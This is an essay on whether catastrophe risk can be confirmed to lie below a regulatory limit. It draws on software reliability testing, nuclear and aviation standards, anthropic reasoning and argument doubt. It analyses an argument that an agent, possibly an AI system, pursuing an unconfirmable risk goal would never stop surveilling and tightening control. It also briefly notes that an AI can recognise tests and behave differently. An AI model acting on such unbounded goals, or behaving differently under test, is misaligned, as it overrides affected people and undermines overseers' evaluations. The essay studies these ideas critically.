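# Can a risk of catastrophe ever be confirmed to lie below a limit? Unverifiable risk thresholds and the regress of confidence

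## What does it mean to confirm that a risk is below a limit?

A risk limit is a number that the probability of a defined catastrophe must stay below over a set period. Engineers and regulators have written such limits for decades. Some flight-critical electronics in airliners must fail less than once in a billion hours, and some railway signalling apparently must fail a thousand times less often than that. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues mention both figures in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, and doubt that anyone could claim with high confidence that a system meets such demands. The US Code of Federal Regulations sets similar limits for nuclear waste. For 10,000 years after disposal, the chance that releases of radioactive material exceed ten times a listed quantity must be less than one in 1,000.

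The same wording can be used to limit much larger dangers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, count a worldwide pandemic among the events that could kill more than a billion people, and note that scientific calculations often give catastrophes of this size very low probabilities. A limit requires only that such a danger be kept small, not abolished, but an inspector cannot measure its probability directly. If nobody can confirm that the limit holds, whoever has to keep to it may never be able to stop gathering evidence, watching people and tightening the rules. Whether this worry is sound depends a good deal on what "the probability" in such an order means, and it could mean at least three things.

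### Chance and credence

When someone is about to toss a coin, the coin, the tosser, the air and the landing surface together give it some definite tendency to fall heads. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, called this tendency the chance of heads. It is a fact about the world that does not depend on what anyone believes. A credence is the probability that a person assigns to heads, given all their evidence and doubts.

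Chance and credence can easily differ, but Lewis thought that one rule, which he named the Principal Principle, connects them. Someone who is sure that the chance of heads is 50 percent, and who has no inside information about how the toss came out, should be 50 percent confident of heads. In symbols, C(A | X and E) = x, where C is the person's credence, A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is the rest of the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, philosophers widely agree that the rule, or something close to it, captures a basic truth about chance, though they argue about its exact form.

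People are seldom sure of a chance, however. Lewis imagines someone who divides their belief among three hypotheses about the coin: 27 percent that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent that it is 80 percent. How strongly should this person believe in heads? The answer is a weighted average:

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62

So the overall credence is 62 percent, even though the person is certain that the chance is not 62 percent, since none of the three hypotheses gives that figure. A credence summarizes everything the person thinks might be true, rather than giving a best guess at the chance, so it can equal a value that the person has ruled out for the chance itself.

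That 62 percent reflects both the randomness of the toss and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, in this case about what sort of coin it is. Evidence from earlier tosses can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. If the person learns that the same coin fell heads on one earlier toss, their credence in heads should rise from 62 to about 68 percent, because that result favours the 80 percent hypothesis. After thousands of earlier tosses, the credence will settle near 35, 50 or 80 percent, and more tosses will hardly change it because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the randomness of the toss. Bishop and colleagues make the same distinction for software, between uncertainty about how a program will behave and uncertainty in the assessment of the program, and they think that software engineers have neglected the latter.

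Someone who divides their belief among several possible chances has higher-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about a probability. The term also covers doubt about one's own judgement, such as whether 51 percent was the right weight to put on the third hypothesis. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981) report that whenever analysts present a risk curve, someone asks how confident they are in it. Since the curve already expresses the analysts' confidence, the questioner seems to be asking "How confident are you in your state of confidence?" Kaplan and Garrick thought this question was undefined and unanswerable as it stands.

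Their remedy was to separate the single probability into a frequency and their beliefs about that frequency. The frequency is how often the harm would occur if the same course of action were taken a great many times. Nobody has run that experiment, so the analysts spread their belief over the values the frequency might take. The average of that spread is their overall probability, as with the 62 percent. The question about confidence now has a definite answer. Whether the same question can be asked about the spread is a problem that goes back to David Hume.

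### Three ways to read one order

Suppose an agent, such as a government agency or an AI system, is ordered to keep the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic below one in a million. An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a germ that people have deliberately altered. The agent can gather evidence, for instance by inspecting laboratories, and tighten control, for instance by restricting who may buy synthetic DNA.

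The order has to specify a time, because chances change. In an example of Lewis's, a person enters a labyrinth with a 42 percent chance of reaching the centre by noon. The chance falls to 26 percent after some bad turns, rises to 78 percent after some lucky ones, and is 100 percent on arrival. For a yearly limit, the natural choice is the chance at the start of the year.

There may be no such thing as the chance of an engineered pandemic, because so much depends on what a few people decide to do. Lewis held that a single event can have a chance even if nothing else like it ever happens. Kaplan and Garrick were more wary of risks that don't depend on an observer. In their experience, an "absolute risk" always turns out, under questioning, to be somebody else's perceived risk, so they speak instead of frequencies in a thought experiment. The difference matters less to the agent than it seems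 to, because on either account there is a number that the agent doesn't know and that evidence can bear on. In practice, that evidence is hard to get, because the best evidence for a chance is usually a frequency and nobody can repeat the same year to measure one.

With that settled, the order could mean any of the following.

- On the *chance reading*, the chance of the pandemic must be below one in a million.
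- On the *credence reading*, the agent's overall credence in the pandemic must be below one in a million, after it has averaged over everything it thinks the chance might be.
- On the *confidence reading*, the agent must be at least so confident, say 95 percent, that the chance is below one in a million.

The confidence reading uses two numbers. The claim is the limit that the risk is said to lie below, and the confidence is the probability that the risk does lie below it. Kaplan and Garrick's diagrams let analysts make statements of this form, for example that they are 90 percent confident that a given level of damage occurs no more often than some frequency.

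An agent can satisfy one of these demands while failing another. The four agents below each split their belief between two possible values of the chance.

| | What the agent believes | True chance | Overall credence | Chance reading | Credence reading | Confidence reading (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99%: 1 in 10 million; 1%: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 10 in a million | holds | fails | holds |
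| B | 80%: 1 in 10 million; 20%: 2 in a million | 2 in a million | about 0.5 in a million | fails | holds | fails |
| C | 99%: 1 in 10 million; 1%: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.2 in a million | fails | holds | holds |
| D | 50%: 1 in 10 million; 50%: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 50 in a million | holds | fails | fails |

Agent A is 99 percent confident that the limit holds, and it does. Yet A's credence in a pandemic is ten times the limit, almost entirely because A gives a 1 percent chance to the risk being one in 1,000, which alone contributes one in 100,000. The credence reading, unlike the confidence reading, depends on how far the risk might exceed the limit. Agent B satisfies the credence reading because, although it thinks there is a one in five chance that the limit has failed, it thinks the risk would then be only twice the limit. Agent C's reasoning satisfies both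 readings, but the risk is in fact above the limit.

If the agent's overall credence in catastrophe is below a twentieth of the limit, it must be more than 95 percent confident that the limit holds. With a limit of one in a million, if it placed 5 percent or more of its belief on chances at or above the limit, that part alone would bring the average up to at least one in 20 million. But high confidence that the limit holds does not guarantee a low overall credence, because the remaining belief could be on any chance, up to certainty.

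People who write rules sometimes mix readings. For the nuclear waste limit, analysts compute a population of curves, each giving the probability of exceeding releases of various sizes. A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires an applicant for approval to demonstrate at least 95 percent statistical confidence that the *mean* of those curves meets the requirement. The mean is the same kind of average that produced the 62 percent, so the rule in effect demands confidence about something like an overall credence.

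### Unmet limits and limits that nobody can show to hold

Agent D's true chance is a tenth of what the order allows, so on the chance reading D has done everything the order requires, though it has no way of knowing this. An agent whose true chance is above the limit may be unable to tell its position from D's. Both lack sufficient evidence that the limit is met, and both will want to do more. If the true chance is too high, a new restriction on laboratories may bring it down to the limit. In D's case, the same restriction would place the same burden on the same people but provide only reassurance.

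Something like this happened at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that went through licensing in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system ran on software, and the original requirement was that the system should fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence, which came from the production process and from testing and analysis of the finished program, supported this figure with enough confidence. The software may have met the requirement all along, but the experts had no way to show it.

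A review of the whole plant found that a looser limit of one failure in 1,000 demands was enough for the software, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the simpler hardware system that backed it up. Regulators accepted the new limit, and later testing showed with high confidence that the software met it, so nobody had to settle whether it met the original one. An agent with a single fixed limit and no authority to revise it cannot resolve the problem this way.

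### The argument for never stopping

The worry about such an agent can now take the form of an argument.

1. The agent finishes its goal only when it has confirmed that the probability of catastrophe is below the limit.
2. Confirmation is never complete: whatever evidence the agent has, some doubt remains.
3. Whatever the agent has done so far, some further act would add to its confidence.
4. As long as its goal is unfinished, the agent has reason to perform any act that would add to its confidence.
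5. Therefore, the agent never has reason to stop.

Premises 2 and 3 are about knowledge, specifically what evidence can establish and whether there is always more of it to get. Their truth doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Premises 1 and 4 are about goals, specifically what counts as finishing one and what an unfinished goal gives an agent reason to do. Someone could accept that doubt is endless but reject the argument because of its account of goals, or accept that account but hold that sometimes no questions remain for evidence to answer.

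The fourth premise is easy to leave out, but without it the argument establishes only that the agent always has *some* reason to go on. The conclusion also requires that nothing else the agent cares about, such as money or the freedom of the people it watches, ever outweighs that reason.

Bishop and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim than the second premise. They say it will "rarely" be possible to collect enough evidence to eliminate doubt, with an exception for exhaustive testing in a few special situations. A year of world history is not one of those situations. Ord and colleagues add that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed, so doubt about an estimate can be reduced but never eliminated. They think a small enough amount of remaining doubt can be acceptable.

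The second premise also demands different things on different readings. On the chance reading, complete confirmation would be certainty about a fact of the world. On the credence reading, the agent only has to consult its own credence, so the doubt must be about whether it has worked that credence out properly. The confidence reading requires less than certainty. Suppose the agent begins with a 40 percent doubt that the limit holds, and each year of work halves that doubt. The doubt never reaches zero and every year improves on the last, as premises 2 and 3 require, yet after three years the agent is 95 percent confident. A defender of the argument will reply that the 95 percent is also a judgement, and as open to doubt as anything else.

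Kaplan and Garrick had already responded to someone who reasons this way. They paraphrase a critic of a well-known study of reactor safety, who argued that the list of ways for things to go wrong is infinite and any analysis is finite: "Thus I am never going to be satisfied." They agree about the list but deny that it is a reason not to build reactors, because any alternative, including doing nothing, needs an analysis with the same gap. This is a good answer for someone choosing between two courses of action. It is less clear how it helps an agent that has one goal and considers it unfinished, since such an agent can accept that every option is uncertain and keep collecting evidence about all of them.

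The first premise depends partly on how the goal is worded. *Containment requirements*, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations on nuclear waste, includes the standard of proof in the goal itself. Under this rule, proof of how a site will perform over such long periods "is not to be had" in the ordinary sense of the word, so an applicant needs "a reasonable expectation" of compliance. The order to keep the probability of a pandemic below one in a million doesn't specify a standard of proof.

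## How long must nothing go wrong before a risk is shown to be small?

The most direct evidence that a risk is small is failure-free evidence, a record of many trials or a long time in which the feared event could have happened but didn't. How much of this evidence is needed to show that a risk lies below a given limit?

Suppose a safety system has a fixed chance p of failing on each demand, meaning each time it is needed, and that the outcome of one demand doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 1,000 or more, the chance of 4,602 successes in a row is at most 0.999⁴⁶⁰², or about 1 percent. So after 4,602 successes, either p is below one in 1,000 or an event with at most about a 1 percent chance has occurred. Bishop and colleagues use this example to show how failure-free demands can support the claim, at 99 percent confidence,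 that the probability of failure is below one in 1,000.

For other limits, the assessor can set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to the doubt they will tolerate and solve for n. When p is small, n is close to 3/p for 95 percent confidence and 4.6/p for 99 percent. A limit of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million failure-free trials for 95 percent confidence, or 4.6 million for 99 percent.

Once the limit is fixed, raising confidence takes relatively few extra trials. In Bishop's example, another 2,300 demands without a failure would cut the doubt from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and 2,300 more would cut it tenfold again. Further testing always adds some confidence, as it must for the argument for never stopping to hold, but the gains soon become tiny. Tightening the limit takes much more testing, since a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many trials for the same confidence.

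The test would also reject most systems whose true failure chance is half the limit, since such a system has about a 90% chance of failing at least once in 4,602 demands. A system is likely to pass only if its failure chance is far below the limit.

Strictly, the 99 percent in the classical calculation is not the probability that the claim is true. It means that a system at or above the limit would pass the test at most 1 percent of the time. To get a probability for the claim itself, the assessor needs a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible values of p before the test. If every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand, then 4,602 successes make the assessor 99 percent confident that p is below one in 1,000. (The classical bound needs one more.)

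### Starting from ignorance

For systems that run continuously, the natural question is how long they will keep running without failing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) answered it for an assessor who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure.

They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). The assessor begins by spreading belief evenly over all possible rates. After t₀ hours without failure, high rates have become hard to believe, and the spread of belief over λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over that spread gives

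P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t + t₀)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and its record justifies no higher estimate. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must already have seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

Under the credence reading of a risk limit, the assessor's probability of a failure in the next hour must fall below the limit. The same formula puts that probability at 1/(t₀ + 1), so a limit of one in a million requires about a million failure-free hours. The confidence reading, at 95 percent, requires about three million. For a limit of one in a billion, the two readings require about one billion and three billion hours.

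Littlewood and Strigini concede that their ignorant assessor is rather unrealistic, since people who evaluate software usually know something about who wrote it and how. So they ask what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the assessor gives the program a 46 percent chance before the test, and in another, 49.9 percent. Almost all of the assessor's final confidence was therefore there before the test began.

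### Can anything shorten the wait?

Finding and removing faults can make a program more reliable, but each further gain can take much more testing. Littlewood and Strigini tabulate the results for a command and control system, using a statistical model to estimate its reliability after each repair. By the 40th failure, the testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times the new estimate. Between those two failures, the estimated mean time grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

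This is because faults differ in how often they cause failures. Those that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and testers remove them. The rest take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and running the program for a long time again seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't.

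Strong prior belief would close the gap, if an assessor could justify it. A developer's past success might help justify it. Suppose a method of writing software has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n. For an assessor who started out knowing nothing about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next program will fall short. Mathematical proof might also help, but a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini think that combining such evidence with a long test would help, though not dramatically.

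A cleverer idea is to estimate the probability that a program has no faults at all. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) develops this idea, which Littlewood suggested. Software doesn't wear out, so a program without faults will never fail, and the probability that a program fails on a given demand cannot exceed the probability that it contains a fault. Proofs and careful development can then count as evidence for a definite claim, that the program has no faults. But to support a limit of one in a billion with that inequality alone, an assessor would have to put the probability of a fault at no more than one in a billion.

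Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached much the same conclusion by a different route in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They consider a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Budgets rarely allow more than ten copies, and even with 10,000 the wait would be 114 years.

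Engineers commonly build reliable hardware from unreliable parts by using several and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testing each program a few million times is feasible, so if failures are independent, redundancy seems to avoid the need to test the whole system for trillions of runs.

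The same problem arises in showing that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But suppose the programmers made similar mistakes, so that two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely turn up no joint failure, and the testers might then declare the programs independent and the system several hundred times safer than it is. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the requirement or give up trying to establish it by experiment, and they find neither option appealing.

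Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows that running tests faster can work for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. But a flight control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at the same rate would save no time, and the testers also have to check whether each output was right.

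Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that engineers can now simulate very long tests. But other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulated surroundings match the real ones and whether the oracle, the procedure that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. If an assessor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the oracle misses the failures that matter, another billion simulated hours will not reduce that doubt.

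Littlewood and Strigini also say that the strictest requirement anyone can confirm depends on the system, on the evidence people can collect about it and on what engineers know about similar systems. Their earlier work is often read as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but it never did. They still think that some requirements are far too strict to confirm, and that regulators have been adding more of them. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the corresponding figure for Sizewell B.

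### Events that can happen only once

Engineers can at least rerun a program after it fails, but the agent that must keep the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic below one in a million has only one world to observe and can't run 10,000 copies of it in parallel.

Suppose that for fifty years somebody could have caused such a pandemic, and nobody has. If we treat each year as a trial, this record rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only yearly chances above about 6 percent. An agent starting from ignorance would put the probability of a pandemic next year at about 2 percent. Confirming the limit from the record alone would take some 3 million years without such a pandemic. If the agent is confident that the limit holds, nearly all of its confidence must come from somewhere else, such as an understanding of how hard it is to cause such a pandemic.

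The record for natural dangers is much longer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The method doesn't require a list of the ways nature might kill everyone, because survival is evidence about all of them together, including any that nobody has thought of.

If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply this to humanity's 200,000 years of survival. At a rate of one in 87,000 a year, surviving that long would be a tenth as probable as it would be if the risk were negligible, so they are modestly confident that the yearly risk is lower than that. At one in 14,000, it would be a millionth as probable, so they are nearly certain that the risk is below that rate. Counting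 from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, they get a bound of one in 870,000 by the one-tenth standard.

These results are consistent with other evidence on extinction. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even the higher estimates for mammals put the typical rate below two extinctions per million years for each species. Still, two million years of survival is not quite enough to support a limit of one in a million, even by a standard of evidence that few regulators would accept.

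More importantly, the bounds cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. They don't apply to nuclear war or engineered germs, and a natural disease may spread further now than it could when people travelled less. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, his estimate implies that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious bound.

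### Does survival count as evidence?

Anyone who consults the historical record is bound to find that humanity has survived, because if it had died out, nobody would be here to look. This is called an observation selection effect, because the evidence comes only from cases where somebody is there to collect it. Does that make the evidence worthless?

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that the need for observers to have survived can at least make the historical record misleading. In their example, there is a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such histories, 50 contain no eruption, and five contain an eruption and survivors. Only one in eleven of these 55 histories contains an eruption, while the true chance is 5.5 times as high. Survivors can never find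 a past case of an event that would certainly kill everyone, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates of such risks deserve no confidence.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examine this worry with models in which early humans needed some further development, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. They vary how that development came about. If it depended on a single lucky step, the correction less than doubles their bounds, however unlikely the step was. This is because where extinction is frequent, the few species that become observers must have done so quickly, so they look back on a shorter past than humans do.

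The correction becomes severe only if the development takes a fixed or nearly fixed time. If it always takes 200,000 years, every observer's species will have survived at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe.

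The philosopher Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed. He compares two studies of a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack learns almost nothing about their diet. But if the researcher had picked the ten at random when they were young, and all had reached 100, that would be impressive evidence for the diet. Which of these studies does humanity's case resemble?

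Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history. She would exist whatever volcanoes did here, so she could have found a dead planet. For her, the long survival of life on Earth is clearly evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence about volcanoes. The only difference is that one knows "I am the human" and the other knows "I am the Martian", and Thomas doesn't see how that bears on eruptions.

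The factor of 5.5 rests on a faulty inference. If the chance of an eruption in each million-year period is one half, survivors should expect to find eruptions in fewer than half of the periods, but it doesn't follow that survivors who find few eruptions should believe the chance is one half. Suppose they look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. If the chance is one half, the probability of that exact history, including their survival, is (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1, or about one in 20,000. If the chance is one in eleven, the probability is (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1, or about one in 285. The history is therefore about 70 times as probable if the chance is one in eleven. The 10 percent chance of surviving the eruption appears in both calculations, so it cancels out.

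Thomas makes a similar complaint about the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who take it as given that humans became observers at some point and count only the length of the record as further evidence. But humans lasted long enough to become observers, which is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, the original, uncorrected bounds return, even in the fixed-time model.

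Thomas's argument depends on a disputed assumption about when to apply Lewis's Principal Principle. When an event affects how many people exist, philosophers disagree about whether people should match their credence to its known chance before or after taking into account who they are. Thomas acknowledges that not everyone will accept his answer, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) tries to derive the correct way to weigh evidence under such selection effects. His treatment of the volcano example nevertheless seems right, and the dispute affects the size of the bounds less than one might expect. If a single lucky step turned humans into observers, the two sides' bounds differ by less than a factor of two. The gap is wider if it took several slow steps, but it becomes severe only if observers had almost no chance of appearing early.

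The natural record supports a far stricter limit for one human-made danger, the possibility that a particle accelerator could set off a catastrophe that destroys the planet. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom try to avoid the selection effect by using the date at which the Earth formed. If cosmic catastrophes often wiped out whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They infer that such catastrophes strike a planet less than about once in a billion years. According to a report they rely on, natural collisions would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so the yearly risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion. The limit can be this strict because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years, whereas engineered pandemics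 have no comparable natural record.

### What the method takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble the system's later use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives an example of how easily this assumption fails. A program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By 28 February 2020 it has run perfectly for some 35,000 hours, and it fails the next day. Another program counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successes. Running a million copies for an hour each would never reveal a fault that takes two hours to appear.

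Daniels and Tudor seem to go too far when they take such cases to show that statistical predictions of software failure don't deserve confidence. If testers had drawn 4,602 dates at random from the calendar, about three would have been leap days, and the first program would have failed. The arithmetic is sound when the tests are a fair sample of real use. But it is hard to know what a fair sample must include, and a tester who hasn't thought of leap years may not think to vary the date. A fair sample is even harder to obtain when an AI system can recognise a test and behave differently.

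Statisticians can loosen some of the assumptions. Bishop and Povyakalo work out what a test record supports when the mix of demands in testing differs from the mix in use (*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). Salako and Zhao drop the assumption that trials are independent and build the assessor's doubts about independence into the calculation (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022).

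The system must also stay the same. Daniels and Tudor point out that a record applies only to one version of a program on one kind of hardware, so the count starts again after a change unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues have a cautious method for carrying some of an old system's record over to its replacement, but it requires an argument about how the two systems are related.

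Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. A worldwide pandemic would be easy to notice, although investigators might not be able to tell whether people had made the germ. The requirement that the system not change is the hardest for the agent to meet. The tools for altering germs improve, and more people learn to use them, so a year without a failure two decades ago is weak evidence about next year. The agent also changes the system whenever it tightens the rules on laboratories. This may lower the risk, but the agent then has to argue again that the years before the change still count as evidence.

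## How far can a calculated risk be trusted?

Without a long record of trials, anyone who wants to know whether a risk is small has to calculate it from physics, engineering drawings or what they know about laboratories. The resulting numbers can be far smaller than any record could support, but the reasoning behind them may contain a mistake.

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues think that a reader who simply adopts this figure is being naive, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that look watertight, many would have hidden flaws. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader needs P(X), which is

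P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here P(not A) is the argument doubt, the probability that the reasoning is unsound, and P(X | not A) is the probability of the catastrophe in that case. In Ord's example, the report looks very solid, so the reader puts the argument doubt at only one in 1,000. The reader also thinks the catastrophe unlikely even if the argument fails, and puts that at one in 1,000 too. The sum is then

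(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report's authors refined their estimate to one in a trillion, or proved that the catastrophe was impossible given their assumptions, the reader's probability would still be one in a million. The second term sets a minimum that no improvement in the first can lower.

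Doubt about the argument can lower the estimated probability of catastrophe as well as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room below it, so practically any other value is higher. For the same reason, doubt should lower an estimate that is close to 100 percent. If the estimate is in the middle, such as 10 percent, an extra one in a million makes no practical difference.

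The minimum matters a great deal on the credence reading of a risk limit. If the limit is one in a million, the credence of the reader in Ord's example is slightly too high to meet it. The same reader easily meets the limit on the confidence reading, because they are 99.9 percent sure of an argument that puts the risk at a thousandth of the limit.

For an engineered pandemic, the second term could well be larger. If an agent's argument for safety relies on secure laboratories and is wrong, the yearly probability of a pandemic might be one in 100. The agent would then need an argument doubt below one in 10,000 to satisfy the credence reading.

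### How often are arguments flawed?

To estimate the argument doubt, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. Someone who works out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes a theory of gravity from Newton or Einstein. The model adds the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and of whichever planets seem to matter, and the calculation turns all this into a probability of impact. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

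P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

This assumes that calculation errors are independent of the other two factors. If each factor has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that the argument is flawed is about three in 1,000.

Nobody has good statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use data from hospitals, where staff calculate doses of medicine and have strong reason to get them right. Across several studies, a median of roughly 5 percent of drug administrations involved an error, and between 15 and 40 percent of those errors were in the dose, which implies a wrong dose about 1 or 2 percent of the time. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are better by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

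Ord and colleagues' other main evidence is the rate at which journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research the rate was 6.3 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

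A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so these figures are less damning than they look. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. Counting every slip as a flaw gives a high P(not A), but P(X | not A) should then be low, because most reports with slips are roughly right. Flaws add to the risk only through the product of these two probabilities, which can't be calculated from error counts alone.

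Errors of theory are harder to count, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal them. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat from the Earth to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is more than a hundred times older than that. Radioactive decay helps to heat the Earth, and nobody knew about radioactivity when he made his estimates.

### Estimates and outcomes

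A more direct test is to compare past estimates with what happened.

| | Estimate | Outcome | Outcome compared with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a Space Shuttle, according to managers | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 flights | about 1,500 times higher |
| Loss of a Space Shuttle, according to engineers | about 1 in 100 flights | 2 in 135 flights | about 1.5 times higher |
| Melting of a nuclear reactor's core | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 5 in about 15,000 reactor-years by 2011 | about 7 times higher |
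| Energy of the Castle Bravo bomb | 4 to 8 megatons | 15 megatons | 2 to 4 times higher |

The two Shuttle estimates come from *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which Feynman wrote for the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Challenger. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The chance of losing two or more in 135 flights is less than one in a million at the managers' figure and about 39 percent at the engineers' figure.

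NASA later reassessed the whole programme, and its revised figures were worse than the engineers' estimate. collectSPACE, a space news site, reports that the study put the risk at one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. *Shuttle Risk Progression* combined a current risk model with lessons from 30 years of flights, according to NASA's summary. But these figures are calculated risks too. If they are right, the chance that the 24 flights before Challenger would all return safely was about 7 percent, so either NASA was lucky or the study somewhat overstates the risk.

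The reactor estimate comes from the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Since then, cores have melted at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and in three reactors at Fukushima. The comparison is rough because the study covered American reactors, while Chernobyl had a very different design, and because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting those three as one event brings the ratio down to about four.

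Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from soon after the test, mentions an earlier surprise, a 1952 hydrogen explosion that released more than five times the energy its makers had predicted.

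Some very low estimates have held up, however. Lotteries depend on them, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, and so do airliners. Regulators require each kind of equipment failure that could bring down an airliner to be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, which together should cause less than one crash in ten million hours. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, and crashes from failed equipment have been rarer than this limit. There have been bad exceptions, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a faulty sensor set off a system that pushed the nose down. Boeing's analysis had assumed that pilots would correct this within seconds.

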